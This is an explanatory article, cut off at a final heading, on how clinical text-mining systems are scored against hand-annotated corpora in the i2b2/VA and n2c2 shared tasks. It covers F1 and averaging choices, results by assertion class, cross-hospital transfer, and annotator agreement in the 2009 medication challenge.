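# Evaluating clinical text-mining systems against annotated corpora: what the i2b2/VA challenges and their successors say about reliability in hospitals

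## Clinical notes, annotated corpora and how extraction is scored

Clinical text mining, also called clinical natural language processing (NLP), uses computer programs to turn the free text in patients' records into structured facts, such as diseases, medications and scan findings. Since 2006, researchers have compared their programs mainly through shared tasks, public competitions in which every team runs its system on the same hand-annotated notes and receives a score. The best-known series began at Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside (i2b2), a research centre in Boston, which ran the 2010 and 2011 rounds with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The series is now called the National NLP Clinical Challenges (n2c2). A hospital considering an extraction tool can often look up such a score, but must then judge how well it applies to the hospital's own notes and patients.

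### What the notes look like

A clinical note is any free text that a health worker writes in a patient's record, such as a discharge summary, a daily progress note or a radiology report. Some notes are ordinary prose, but many are terse and heavily abbreviated. Savkov, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *Annotating patient clinical records with syntactic chunks and named entities*, worked with 750 notes from British general practices. One of their examples is coded only as "Telephone encounter", and all the medical information is in the accompanying text, which begins "tel from wife pt v scared re mri". Another, about a patient with heart failure, includes "creps R base only. jvp not seen", which a doctor reads as crackles at the base of the right lung only, with no visible pulse in the jugular vein. It ends with the plan "bloods 2/7, rv 1w", meaning blood tests in two days and a review in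 a week, but a program could easily mistake "2/7" for a date.

Hospital notes bring further difficulties. Section headings change the meaning of the text below them, so "diabetes" under "Family History" probably refers to a relative. Templates add long lists of symptoms the patient does not have. Staff can also copy yesterday's note into today's, so a pneumonia that has cleared up can stay in the text for days. Off-the-shelf language tools, trained mostly on edited text, do poorly on these notes. *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing*, a scoping review, attributes this partly to abbreviations, jargon, skipped words, and line breaks in place of punctuation.

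Hospitals want the facts in clinical notes because much of what they know about patients is recorded nowhere else. *Selected articles from the BioCreative/OHNLP challenge 2018* (Liu, Wang and Liu, 2019) describes the vast majority of electronic record data as free text, and lists decision support, research and public health monitoring among its uses. The coded fields can be badly incomplete, as Savkov and colleagues show by recounting a study of 344 women in the year before a diagnosis of ovarian cancer. When researchers tagged the notes by hand, the estimated incidence of each of five common symptoms was at least 40 percentage points higher than the codes alone suggested. Automatic extraction is needed because nobody can read every patient's notes that carefully by hand.

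### How a shared task works

If each research group defines the problem in its own way, nobody can compare the results. Filannino and Uzuner (2018), in *Advancing the State of the Art in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, give this as a main reason for shared tasks. Özlem Uzuner has led the i2b2 and n2c2 series. The organisers of a shared task first obtain notes from one or more hospitals. Before outsiders may see the notes, someone has to de-identify them by removing names, dates and other details that could identify a patient. Software does part of this, but people often have to check the result by hand.

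The organisers then write guidelines on what annotators should mark and where each marked phrase begins and ends. Sensible guidelines can differ. Deléger, Campillos and colleagues (2017), in *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*, compared those of several corpora. Annotators for i2b2 marked noun and adjective phrases, including articles and possessives, while annotators for MiPACQ, a corpus with many colon cancer notes, marked only noun phrases. The correct answer might be "her diabetes" under the i2b2 rules but "diabetes" under rules that exclude articles and possessives. A system trained on one convention therefore loses points under the other even when it has identified the right condition.

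Annotation is the expensive part because it requires medically trained people. Savkov and colleagues write that, for the i2b2 corpora, two annotators worked independently where possible and an adjudicator settled their differences. The settled version is the reference standard, and every score measures agreement with it. The organisers give the teams some of the annotated notes as training data and withhold the rest as the test set.

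n2c2's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* for the 2011 challenge shows how the rest went. The task was coreference, working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Teams had to submit a signed data use agreement at least a month before the release, and the hospitals that donated the notes had to approve the paperwork. Training notes were due out on 1 June and test notes on 1 August, and teams had until the end of 3 August to upload their output. Each team could submit up to three runs for each tier of the challenge. The organisers asked teams to stop development as soon as they downloaded the test notes. The short window left little time for tuning a system to the test set, though the rule itself depended on honesty. A ranking that takes the best of three runs also flatters every team a little.

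Some tasks supply part of the answer. In the 2022 medication task, teams had to find drug mentions, decide whether the note discussed a change to each drug, and then classify the change, for instance as a start or a stop. According to n2c2's *Track 1*, there were 400 training notes and 100 test notes. The organisers released the test material in three stages: plain notes, then notes with the correct drug mentions marked, and finally notes with the correct change events marked as well. Testing in stages lets researchers see which step fails, but in a hospital nobody marks the drugs first, so only the score on plain notes resembles real use. The difference can be large. Filannino and Uzuner report a 2015 task in which systems had to fill in details about disorders. The winning system scored 88.6% when the organisers supplied the positions of the disorders and 80.8% when it had to find them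 itself, though the second measure also counted its mistakes in finding them.

### Why so few notes carry the field

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets out the identifying details that hospitals must protect. De-identification is the usual way to share notes under that law, but Filannino and Uzuner explain that it keeps collections small because manual review takes time and money, and expert annotation often takes more. De-identification can also remove useful medical content, and it can leave patients identifiable. For example, HIPAA allows a patient's profession to stay in the text, and a rare profession can point to one person.

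Researchers therefore return to the same few sources. Gao, Dligach and colleagues (2021), in *A Scoping Review of Publicly Available Language Tasks in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, found 47 tasks in 35 papers published between 2007 and 2021. Fifteen of the tasks used MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and eight used notes from Partners HealthCare in the same city. Most other sources were also large academic hospitals, where trainees write many of the notes. Community hospitals may document care differently. Discharge summaries were the most common note type, used in 17 tasks. Doctors write them at the end of a stay, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a tool can alert staff while the patient is still in hospital. None of the 35 papers justified its sample size.

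Some i2b2 tasks reuse notes from earlier ones, which narrows the evidence further. The workshop page *The 7th Clinical Natural Language Processing Workshop* explains that i2b2 released each task's notes to other researchers a year after the task ended, and that several teams have since added their own annotations. The 2011 coreference task took most of its files from the 2010 corpus, and a 2018 task on selecting patients for clinical trials reused 288 patients from 2014. Good scores on two i2b2 tasks can therefore come from the same patients and the same doctors' writing habits, which makes them weaker evidence than scores from two unrelated hospitals. n2c2's *Data Sets* states that ethics board limits restrict part of the 2010 data and all of the 2016 data to participants in the original challenges.

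The table draws on that page and, for the last round, on n2c2's *2022 Challenge*.

| Year | Task | Note source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | De-identification; smoking status | Partners |
| 2008 | Obesity and related diseases | Partners |
| 2009 | Medications | Partners |
| 2010 | Concepts, assertions, relations | Partners, Beth Israel Deaconess, University of Pittsburgh |
| 2011 | Coreference | As 2010, plus Mayo Clinic |
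| 2012 | Order of events in time | Partners, Beth Israel Deaconess |
| 2014 | De-identification; heart disease risk factors | Partners |
| 2016 | De-identification; severity of psychiatric symptoms | Partners |
| 2018 | Trial eligibility; adverse drug events and medications | Partners (2014 notes); MIMIC |
| 2019 | Sentence similarity; family history; mapping concepts to standard codes | Synthetic notes (Mayo Clinic); earlier i2b2 notes |
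| 2022 | Medication changes; social circumstances; reasoning in progress notes | Partners; MIMIC and University of Washington; MIMIC |

The i2b2 centre closed in 2014, and Harvard Medical School took over its data and challenges, now called n2c2 in memory of the old name. The last challenge listed in n2c2's *Past Challenges* is from 2022. Other organisers have continued the format. In *Overview of the 2025 Shared Task on Chemotherapy Treatment Timeline Extraction*, Yao, Hochheiser and colleagues (2025) drew on the records of more than 70,000 cancer patients and annotated a subset. MEDIQA, another series, included a 2026 task on extracting observations from nurses' dictations.

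### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring starts with three counts. A true positive (TP) is an item that the system returns and that is also in the reference standard. A false positive (FP) is an item that the system returns and the reference lacks. A false negative (FN) is an item in the reference that the system fails to return. From these come three measures:

- Precision: P = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the system's output that is correct. Medicine calls this positive predictive value.
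- Recall: R = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the reference that the system finds. Medicine calls this sensitivity.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of the two.

Scoring excludes true negatives because a note contains an almost unlimited number of phrases that are not medical concepts, and a system would otherwise earn credit for ignoring each one.

Evaluators must decide separately what counts as "the same item". CLEF eHealth, a European series of shared tasks on health text, defines two versions of F1 for finding disorders. Exact scoring requires the system's phrase to begin and end where the reference phrase does. Relaxed scoring, which some organisers call lenient or overlapping, requires only that the two phrases overlap.

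Suppose the reference standard for a note has 10 concepts and a system also returns 10. Eight match exactly. One has the wrong boundary, because the system returns "renal failure" where the reference has "acute renal failure". One is spurious, and the system misses one reference concept. Exact scoring counts the boundary error twice, with "renal failure" as a false positive and "acute renal failure" as a false negative. The counts are TP = 8, FP = 2 and FN = 2, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. Relaxed scoring counts the overlapping pair as a true positive, so the counts become TP = 9, FP = 1 and FN = 1, and F1 rises to 0.90.

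Because of this double penalty, a system can get a higher exact score by missing a disease than by finding it one word short, although a doctor would much prefer the second. If the system had returned nothing for the kidney failure, exact scoring would give TP = 8, FP = 1 and FN = 2, and F1 would rise to 0.84. Relaxed scoring is too lenient. It gives full credit for "pain" where the note has "chest pain", and a system could collect easy matches by returning very long phrases. Ideally a paper reports both exact and relaxed scores, and a reader comparing two systems should at least check that their scores are of the same kind.

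F1 also hides the balance between false alarms and misses. Savkov and colleagues report that the study of ovarian cancer symptoms included an automatic method with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.46, which gives an F1 of 0.62. A second system with those two values swapped would have the same F1. The first system misses more than half of the recorded symptoms, while more than half of what the second returns is wrong. The first may do well enough for a researcher who wants a clean list of cases, but a screening programme would probably prefer the second if staff have time to check its output.

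When a task has several types of item, the organisers must also choose how to average the scores. A micro-average adds up the counts for all types and computes one score from the totals, so common types dominate. A macro-average computes a score for each type and takes the mean, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Suppose a system has TP = 95, FP = 5 and FN = 5 on a common type, and TP = 2, FP = 8 and FN = 8 on a rare one. The F1 scores are 0.95 and 0.20, the micro-average is 0.88 and the macro-average is 0.575. If the rare type is an allergic reaction to a drug, the micro-average is a poor guide to safety, because the system misses eight of the ten reactions.

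All of these measures compare a system's output with a reference standard, which Gao and colleagues regard as only one part of validating a system. They recommend that future tasks also test systems in simulated clinical practice.

### From rules to language models

Early systems relied largely on hand-written rules. One British program, described by Savkov and colleagues, combined medical dictionaries, spelling correction and phrase patterns. It reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 on records connected with a death, but recall fell to 0.77 on general records. Trained classifiers learn from annotated notes instead. A common one was the conditional random field, which labels each word using its neighbours. By 2018, Filannino and Uzuner found, almost all the top systems for finding named items used it or a neural network that reads the sentence in both directions. Then came language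 models such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of unannotated text before developers adapt them to a task. The change was gradual, and *Family history extraction from synthetic clinical narratives*, on the 2019 task, lists BERT alongside conditional random fields and hand-written rules. By 2025 teams at the Clinical NLP Workshop were fine-tuning large language models. On the 2010 concept task, HyperAI's leaderboard, *Clinical Concept Extraction On 2010 I2B2Va*, shows exact F1 rising from 85.23 for an early classifier to 90.25 for a large BERT model with further training on MIMIC notes. However, the later developers no longer faced a hidden test set, and because n2c2 now releases only part of the 2010 data, scores from different years may not be based on the same notes.

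## The 2010 i2b2/VA challenge

The 2010 challenge had three tasks. Teams had to find medical concepts in notes (the task behind those leaderboard scores), decide the status of each medical problem, and work out how the concepts were related. Researchers have since reused the notes to compare negation detectors and test large language models.

### The notes

The corpus had 349 training notes and 477 test notes. n2c2's call for participation lists three sources: Partners HealthCare, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. All three supplied discharge summaries, and Pittsburgh also supplied progress notes. The organisers planned to release the first training notes on 15 April 2010 and the test notes on 22 July, which would give teams about three months to build a system.

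The figures below come from a breakdown of the training notes by source, which one of the teams later published in *Using machine learning for concept extraction on clinical documents from multiple data sources* (Torii, Wagholikar and Liu, 2011).

| Source | Note type | Notes | Problems | Tests | Treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | Discharge summaries | 73 | 4,187 | 3,036 | 3,073 |
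| Partners | Discharge summaries | 97 | 2,886 | 1,572 | 1,771 |
| Pittsburgh | Discharge summaries | 98 | 2,728 | 1,217 | 2,308 |
| Pittsburgh | Progress notes | 81 | 2,167 | 1,544 | 1,348 |
| Total | | 349 | 11,968 | 7,369 | 8,500 |

Summaries from Beth Israel Deaconess were long, with about 141 marked concepts each, compared with 62 to 64 in the other three sets. The hospital therefore supplied 37% of the training concepts from 21% of the notes, and a system trained on the whole corpus learned more from it than you would expect from its share of the notes.

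The organisers had already divided the text into tokens (words and punctuation marks), with roughly one sentence or list item on each line, which made it simple to compare phrase boundaries across teams. A hospital's own notes don't come divided this way. A program that divides them badly will make further mistakes when it looks for concepts, and the 2010 scores don't account for these mistakes.

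### The three tasks

An invented sentence can show what each task required: "No fever, but the chest x-ray looked suspicious for pneumonia, so we started ceftriaxone."

In the first task, concept extraction, a system had to find the phrases that name a problem, a test or a treatment. Here "fever" and "pneumonia" are problems, "the chest x-ray" is a test and "ceftriaxone", an antibiotic, is a treatment. Many systems labelled every token as the beginning of a concept, inside a concept or outside any concept. In the example, "the" begins a test, "chest" and "x-ray" are inside it, and "looked" is outside. A program has to look ahead to label "chest" because, as Torii and colleagues point out, "chest pain" is a problem, "chest x-ray" a test and "chest tube" a treatment.

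The second task, assertion classification, concerned only the problems. A system had to give each one of six labels:

- Present: the patient has the problem.
- Absent: the patient does not have it, like the fever in the example.
- Possible: the writer suspects it, like the pneumonia.
- Hypothetical: it may arise later, as in "return if you develop a fever".
- Conditional: it arises only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness on exertion. The guidelines also put allergies here.
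- Not associated with the patient: it belongs to someone else, usually a relative.

The third task was to classify relations between a treatment and a problem, a test and a problem, or two problems. In the example, the x-ray revealed the pneumonia, and the doctors gave ceftriaxone to treat it. *Knowledge-rich temporal relation identification and classification in clinical notes* explains that annotators marked relations only within a sentence. If the next sentence were "She then developed a rash", the task would not cover the link between the antibiotic and the rash, although that link could be the most important fact in the note.

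For the second and third tasks, the organisers supplied the correct concepts, so the scores exclude mistakes in finding them. Torii and colleagues' system found 78.4% of the problems in the test notes, and the best assertion classifier correctly labelled 93.6% of the problems it was given. If the classifier had been equally accurate on that system's output, only about 73% of the problems would have been both found and correctly labelled. The real figure could be higher or lower, because problems that are hard to find may also be hard to label.

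### The ranking

The organisers received 22 systems for concepts, 21 for assertions and 16 for relations. The National Research Council of Canada (NRC) won the first two tasks. Its F1 scores (out of 100) were 85.2 for concepts with exact matching, 92.4 for concepts with relaxed matching and 93.6 for assertions. The best relation score, by a team from the University of Texas at Dallas, was lower at 73.7, even though the organisers had supplied the concepts.

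In a news release, the Government of Canada (2011) announced that the NRC had outperformed 40 teams from four continents and that its systems were the state of the art for all three tasks. No task had more than 22 systems, so the figure of 40 may include teams that entered other tasks or registered without submitting a system. The release also omitted the Texas team's narrow lead on relations.

Nearly all the best systems used machine learning. The NRC's concept system labelled whole phrases instead of single words and also used unannotated text. The Texas team used a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. Hand-written rules were still used, but mainly to provide inputs for such classifiers. *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records* (Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues) describes a system of this kind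 from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. One component identified words that signal negation or doubt and how much of the sentence each one affected. Rules then combined those signals into a provisional status for each problem, and a statistical classifier used that status, the surrounding words and the section heading to choose the final label.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Every problem in the assertion task receives exactly one label, so the micro-averaged F1 is the share of problems labelled correctly. Of the 18,550 problems in the test notes, the NRC's first-place system mislabelled about 1,183 and MITRE's mislabelled 1,219, a gap of roughly 36 labels, or 0.19 points. MITRE submitted three runs that differed only in one setting, which controls how closely the classifier fits its training data. Their scores ranged from 93.08 to 93.43, a wider spread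 than the gap between MITRE and the NRC.

MITRE's significance tests give a rough idea of how large a gap between scores must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Clark and colleagues added groups of clues to their classifier one at a time and compared the versions on the test notes with a paired randomisation test, which repeatedly swaps two systems' answers at random and counts how often a gap as large as the real one appears. A gain of 0.11 points could easily have been luck (p = 0.19), but a gain of 0.35 points almost certainly was not (p = 0.0003). However, two versions of one system make mostly the same mistakes, which makes small differences easier to detect. Separate teams' systems disagree more often, so a gap between them must be larger to be statistically significant.

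By a simple paired calculation, the NRC's lead over MITRE would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two systems shared well over 80% of their errors, which seems unlikely. Its lead over the sixth-placed team, from the University of Utah, was 0.61 points, or about 113 labels, which would be significant even if the two systems had no errors in common. But the calculation treats each problem as independent, and errors tend to cluster within notes, so even this lead is less certain than it looks. The NRC's system was probably better than the sixth team's, but these scores don't establish that it was better than MITRE's.

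Both of the other teams soon beat the winning score. MITRE reached 94 after fixing a fault in how its program looked up words, and Utah reached 94.2 after changing its method. These scores are not directly comparable with the official ranking, because both teams had by then studied their errors on the test notes.

### Assertion scores by class

*Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) describes the Utah system and gives the winner's score for each label. The table lists the winner's scores alongside MITRE's.

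| Label | Test problems | Share | NRC (1st) | MITRE | Utah (6th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 13,025 | 70.2% | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Absent | 3,609 | 19.5% | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Possible | 883 | 4.8% | 64.3 | 63.0 | 57.9 |
| Hypothetical | 717 | 3.9% | 88.4 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Conditional | 171 | 0.9% | 26.3 | 42.2 | 35.7 |
| Someone else's | 145 | 0.8% | 82.4 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Micro-average | 18,550 | 100% | 93.6 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
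| Macro-average | | | 75.3 | 78.4 | 76.4 |

The winner's macro-average is 18 points below its micro-average because "present" and "absent" make up nearly 90% of the cases. A program that labelled those two perfectly and got every other problem wrong would still have a micro-average of 89.7. Of these three systems, MITRE's has the highest macro-average and the official winner has the lowest, mostly because of the 171 conditional cases. The macro-average is unstable with so few cases, so it doesn't show that MITRE had the best system. But a hospital that cared about the rare labels would have had no reason to prefer the winner.

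The rare labels can matter greatly to a patient's care. MITRE's system labelled 383 of the 883 possible problems as present, so a suspected lung clot or cancer could enter the record as a disease that no doctor had confirmed. It also attributed 24 of their relatives' problems to patients. A mother's breast cancer recorded as her daughter's could affect the daughter's screening or insurance. Of the 171 conditional problems, the system labelled 112 as present and four as absent. Chest pain that comes only with exercise suggests something different from chest pain at rest, and a drug allergy marked as absent could lead someone to prescribe the drug.

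In 70% of its mistakes, MITRE's system chose "present" for a problem that had another status. The two largest groups were 383 suspected problems and 264 absent ones. A list of current problems built from this output would therefore tend to show patients as sicker than they are. Staff would have to delete false entries, and some might stop trusting the list.

Good scores on a rare label can also depend on how a hospital lays out its notes. MITRE's system correctly recognised 113 problems as someone else's, and 104 of those were under a "Family History" heading. It wrongly assigned 24 relatives' problems to the patient, all of them elsewhere in the notes, in sentences such as "Her brother had developed the typical rash". Hypothetical problems were similar, as about 70% of the correct answers were in sections on instructions or medication. The F1 of 86.9 could fall sharply at a hospital whose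 doctors put family history in an ordinary paragraph.

Part of the trouble with conditional problems came from errors in the reference standard. The guidelines made allergies conditional, but Clark and colleagues found that annotators had labelled some of them as present, in both the training and the test notes. They also found that one patient's loose bowel movements were marked as present after they had resolved, although the guidelines would make them absent. Inconsistent labels in the training notes make the rules harder for a system to learn, and wrong labels in the test notes cause it to lose points for correct answers.

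The Utah team partly corrected this weakness. Its original system had a classifier for every pair of labels and let them vote, a method that does badly when some labels are rare. The team replaced this with one classifier per label, each separating that label from all the others, and used the label with the highest confidence. In tests on the training notes, that change alone raised recall for conditional problems from 9.7% to 27.2%, though precision fell from 100% to 77.8%. The team also added a clue for headings that mention allergies. On the test notes, the finished system found 30.4% of conditional problems, up from 22.2%, and 54.4% of possible ones, up from 45.3%. The allergy clue depends on how the 2010 guidelines classify allergies, and would be useless or harmful at a hospital that classifies them differently.

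### Training on one hospital and testing on another

The official ranking used test notes from the same hospitals as the training notes, so it did not measure how well systems handled notes from an unfamiliar source. Torii and colleagues used the training notes to measure this. They divided the notes into four sets, one for each row of the table of sources, trained a concept tagger on each of the 15 possible combinations of sets, and tested each tagger on every set. Where the training and test sets overlapped, they used tenfold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the notes, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every note has been used for testing.

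A tagger trained on one source generally did worse on another, though the size of the drop varied. Taggers trained on the Beth Israel Deaconess notes transferred relatively well, which the researchers attributed to the large vocabulary of those notes. Adding a second source to the training data usually improved results clearly, but adding a third or fourth helped little. A tagger trained on all four matched or came close to the best result on each.

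Vocabulary explains much of the drop. The training notes contain 6,009 different phrases for problems, and nearly 80% of these appear only once. The most common, "hypertension", accounts for 1.2% of all mentions. To measure how much vocabulary the hospitals share, the researchers made a dictionary of the problems marked in each set of notes and searched the other sets for exact matches. The dictionary from Partners matched only 34% of the problem mentions in the Beth Israel Deaconess notes, and the one from Pittsburgh's progress notes matched 28% of those in the Partners notes. A trained tagger does much better because it also uses context, such as "history of" before a problem. But clinical notes are full of bare lists, which provide little context, so the tagger depends on the phrase having appeared in its training notes.

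Even with training notes from the same hospital as the test notes, results varied by source. The best F1 for each source and concept type ranged from 78.7, for tests at Beth Israel Deaconess, to 89.0, for problems in Pittsburgh's progress notes. Those progress notes were the most repetitive. Matching them against a dictionary of their own problem phrases gave an F1 of 65.1, compared with 40.7 to 50.0 when each of the other sets was matched against its own dictionary. Many of the repeated phrases were trivial, such as the word "Low" after a laboratory value, which annotators had marked as a problem, so high scores on these notes partly reflect easy, frequent items.

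The study is a limited test of transfer. Adding a second hospital's notes also increased the amount of training data, and scores were still rising with more data, so some of the gain probably came from quantity alone. The Beth Israel Deaconess notes likewise had the most marked concepts as well as the widest vocabulary. All four sets followed the same annotation guidelines and came from large American medical centres. A hospital in another country, or one that defined a "problem" differently, could see a larger drop than any in this experiment.

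Torii and colleagues originally built their software to find the names of genes and proteins in research papers. For the challenge, they removed its hand-written correction rules, which suited only that kind of text, and replaced its gene dictionary with clinical terms. They describe the adaptation as rapid, and the system scored 81.3 in the official test, about four points behind the winner. They warn that intensive tuning takes time, brings diminishing gains, and can tie a system to one corpus and its annotation guidelines. Competitions reward this kind of tuning because they rank systems by differences as small as a tenth of a point, without considering how well they work on other text.

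### The loss of the Pittsburgh notes

The public release no longer includes the Pittsburgh notes, which is a substantial change. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, a 2019 study, used the remaining 170 training notes and 256 test notes, all discharge summaries from Partners and Beth Israel Deaconess.

| | Original | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
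| Training notes | 349 | 170 |
| Training concepts | 27,837 | 16,523 |
| Test notes | 477 | 256 |
| Test concepts | 45,009 | 31,161 |

The reduced corpus has about 40% fewer training concepts, and it tests systems on a different mix of notes. It no longer includes progress notes, which were the only notes in the corpus that staff wrote while the patient was still in hospital. Both remaining sources are in Boston, and Beth Israel Deaconess alone now supplies 62% of the training concepts. Researchers can no longer repeat the full experiment by Torii and colleagues with the public release.

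A score on the reduced corpus is therefore not comparable with those in the 2010 ranking. Suppose the winning concept system had scored 88 on the Pittsburgh test notes and 84 on the rest. Since Pittsburgh supplied 31% of the test concepts, its overall score would have been about 85.2, its actual score in 2010. On the reduced set, the same system would score 84 with identical output. The 88 and 84 are invented, but a drop is plausible given how well taggers did on Pittsburgh's progress notes. Retraining on fewer notes would probably lower the score further.

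The same caution applies to the five-point rise on HyperAI's leaderboard. Language models have very likely improved on the classifiers of 2010, but a fair comparison would require running the old and new systems on the same version of the corpus. A paper that reports a score on "i2b2 2010" should state how many notes it used, since a count of 256 test notes identifies the reduced set.

### The case for shared tasks

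D'Avolio, Hirschman and colleagues (2011) set out the organisers' case for such challenges in *Overcoming barriers to NLP for clinical text*, an editorial published alongside the results. They observe that research on clinical text began in the 1960s but progressed more slowly than work on other kinds of language, and they blame this first on a lack of data. Hospitals feared for patients' privacy and worried that outsiders might discover poor practices. A news summary of the editorial, HealthExec's *JAMIA*, adds that each laboratory therefore annotated its own small collection, and that one group's software could not easily replace another's.

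Besides making results comparable, shared tasks attract researchers from neighbouring fields and give new groups early results to use in funding applications. The 2010 challenge showed some of these benefits. Torii and colleagues entered with software for gene names, and they could compare hospitals only because the organisers had persuaded three hospitals to release notes. MITRE and Utah could explain their errors in detail because they had the reference answers for every problem.

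The six people who wrote the editorial were hardly neutral. Four, including Özlem Uzuner and Wendy Chapman, sat on the organising committee of the 2010 challenge, and a fifth, Lynette Hirschman, belonged to the MITRE team. Most of the benefits they list are for research. Common measures and new entrants to the field may eventually lead to better tools for patients, but the list includes no direct evidence that they do. Shared tasks also often set the standard format and conventions for a field, which the editorial counts as a benefit but which can cause harm. A weak decision in one set of guidelines, such as the treatment of allergies in 2010, can spread to systems that other people build later.

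The same authors acknowledged that challenges would not be enough. They wanted wider access to data, shared software infrastructure, and better engineering so that other people could install and use the programs. They also wanted clinicians and other users to take part in development and, as quoted by HealthExec, urged researchers to go beyond "the status quo of incremental improvement". Torii and colleagues noted a more specific gap in the 2010 concept task, which only required programs to find each phrase and its type. In practice, a program must also map each phrase to an entry in a standard vocabulary such as SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of medical terms, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same disease.

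Hirschman (2012) went further in slides on the 2011 i2b2 coreference task, calling for evaluation based on a clinical task. For the invented pneumonia note, that might mean giving the extracted facts to infection-control staff and checking whether they find more true cases, or find them sooner, than colleagues without the tool.

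## The 2009 medication challenge and the reliability of reference annotations

Systems lost points for correct answers because of the mislabelled allergies in the 2010 corpus. Every score depends on a reference standard made by people reading difficult notes, so it matters how often those people are wrong. The i2b2 organisers had studied this in the 2009 medication challenge, where the competing teams annotated the test notes themselves.

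### How the teams made the reference standard

The 2009 task was to find each medication in a discharge summary, along with its dosage, mode (such as by mouth), frequency, duration and the reason for taking it. The organisers released 696 summaries for development but annotated only 17 of them. They wanted to encourage systems that learn from unannotated text, according to the call for participation on n2c2's site. But 15 of the 20 entries were rule-based, according to Halgrim, Xia and colleagues (2010) in *Extracting Medication Information from Discharge Summaries*. The winning team, from the University of Sydney, annotated 145 summaries itself and combined rules with machine learning.

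The organisers set aside another 547 summaries for testing. The planned schedule gave teams three days in August to run their systems on these summaries and upload the output. The organisers then gave each annotator 10 summaries, due about two weeks later. Two people from different teams annotated each summary, and someone from a third team settled their disagreements. The teams completed 251 summaries this way. At 10 summaries per person, the double annotation alone would occupy about 50 people, more than most research groups could hire. Because teams had already submitted their output, nobody could tune a system to the answers, and mixing the teams made it harder for annotators to favour their own.

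The teams' annotators worked from suggestions by the competing systems. According to *Community annotation experiment for ground truth generation for the i2b2 medication challenge* (2010), the organisers pooled the three system outputs with the most annotations for each summary. They also had experts annotate from the pool and, separately, from the raw text. The teams' annotators agreed with one another about as well as the experts did, whether or not the experts had used the pool. The teams' reference standard reached an F1 above 0.90 when scored against the experts' standard.

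The organisers concluded that the community could produce high-quality annotations even for an intricate medical task. The experiment clearly worked as a way of getting 251 annotated summaries at little cost. But if two versions list the same number of items, an F1 of 0.90 means one item in ten in each has no match in the other.

### How to measure agreement

When annotators label a fixed list of items, as in the 2010 assertion task, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

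κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each annotator randomly labels 90% of problems "present" and 10% "absent". They would still agree on 82% of the problems, but their kappa would be zero because kappa corrects for chance agreement.

Kappa also requires a count of the items that both annotators left unmarked, which are the true negatives that scoring leaves out. That count, and therefore kappa, depends on whether an evaluator counts every possible phrase, only noun phrases or individual words.

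Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that F1 avoids the problem. Let *a* be the number of phrases that both annotators marked, *b* the number that only the first marked, *c* the number that only the second marked, and *d* the unknown number that neither marked. If the first annotator serves as the reference and the second as the system, then P = a/(a + c), R = a/(a + b) and

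F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

The formula no longer contains the unknown *d*. Swapping the annotators exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so it doesn't matter who serves as the reference. F1 is the share of the two annotators' combined marks that the other annotator matched. Statisticians call this positive specific agreement.

The same paper shows that kappa approaches F1 as the number of negatives grows. Written with these counts, kappa is

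κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When *d* is very large, the terms without it are negligible, and *d* cancels from the rest, leaving 2a/(2a + b + c). The table shows this for two annotators who marked the same 80 phrases and each marked 10 that the other did not.

| Phrases neither marked | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.798 | 0.889 |
| 1,000 | 0.982 | 0.879 | 0.889 |
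| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.889 |

Raw agreement is nearly useless here because it mostly counts text that nobody would have marked. F1 lets a reader compare the annotators' agreement with a system's score on the same scale.

### Agreement by field

Annotators agree far more on some facts than on others. *A distributable German clinical corpus containing cardiovascular clinical routine doctor's letters* reports agreement for each type of medication detail after three rounds of annotation. The table shows the last round's figures beside the scores of Halgrim and colleagues' system on the 2009 test notes. That system did not compete because its developers belonged to the organising team, but its score of 84.1 out of 100 on the official measure would have placed it second.

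| Field in 2009 | Items in test notes | System F1 | Annotator F1, German letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication name | 8,495 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Dosage | 4,387 | 0.93 | 0.89 (strength) |
| Frequency | 3,999 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Mode | 3,307 | 0.93 | 0.61 (route) |
| Duration | 511 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Reason | 1,342 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The comparison is rough because the two corpora differ in language and guidelines, and the German figures are based on matching individual words, whereas the system had to match whole phrases. Still, the results in the last two rows probably have different explanations. The German annotators agreed fairly well on durations, so a better system could likely find many more of them. Halgrim and colleagues attribute the low scores to long phrases with few reliable cues, and their system had few durations to learn from.

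Reasons are harder, because the annotators themselves reached only 0.41. In one 2009 example, the reason for taking nitroglycerin is "vague chest discomfort", which appears two lines before the drug. Readers can easily disagree about which earlier complaint a drug was meant to treat and how many words of it to mark. More practice did not resolve the disagreement among the German annotators, whose agreement on reasons rose from 0.21 to 0.45 and then fell.

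Durations and reasons make up only 8% of the items in the test notes, so the system's overall F1 for single fields was still 0.87. The system found barely a third of the reasons, so that figure would be of little use to a hospital that wanted to know why its patients were taking a drug.

### Whether agreement is a ceiling

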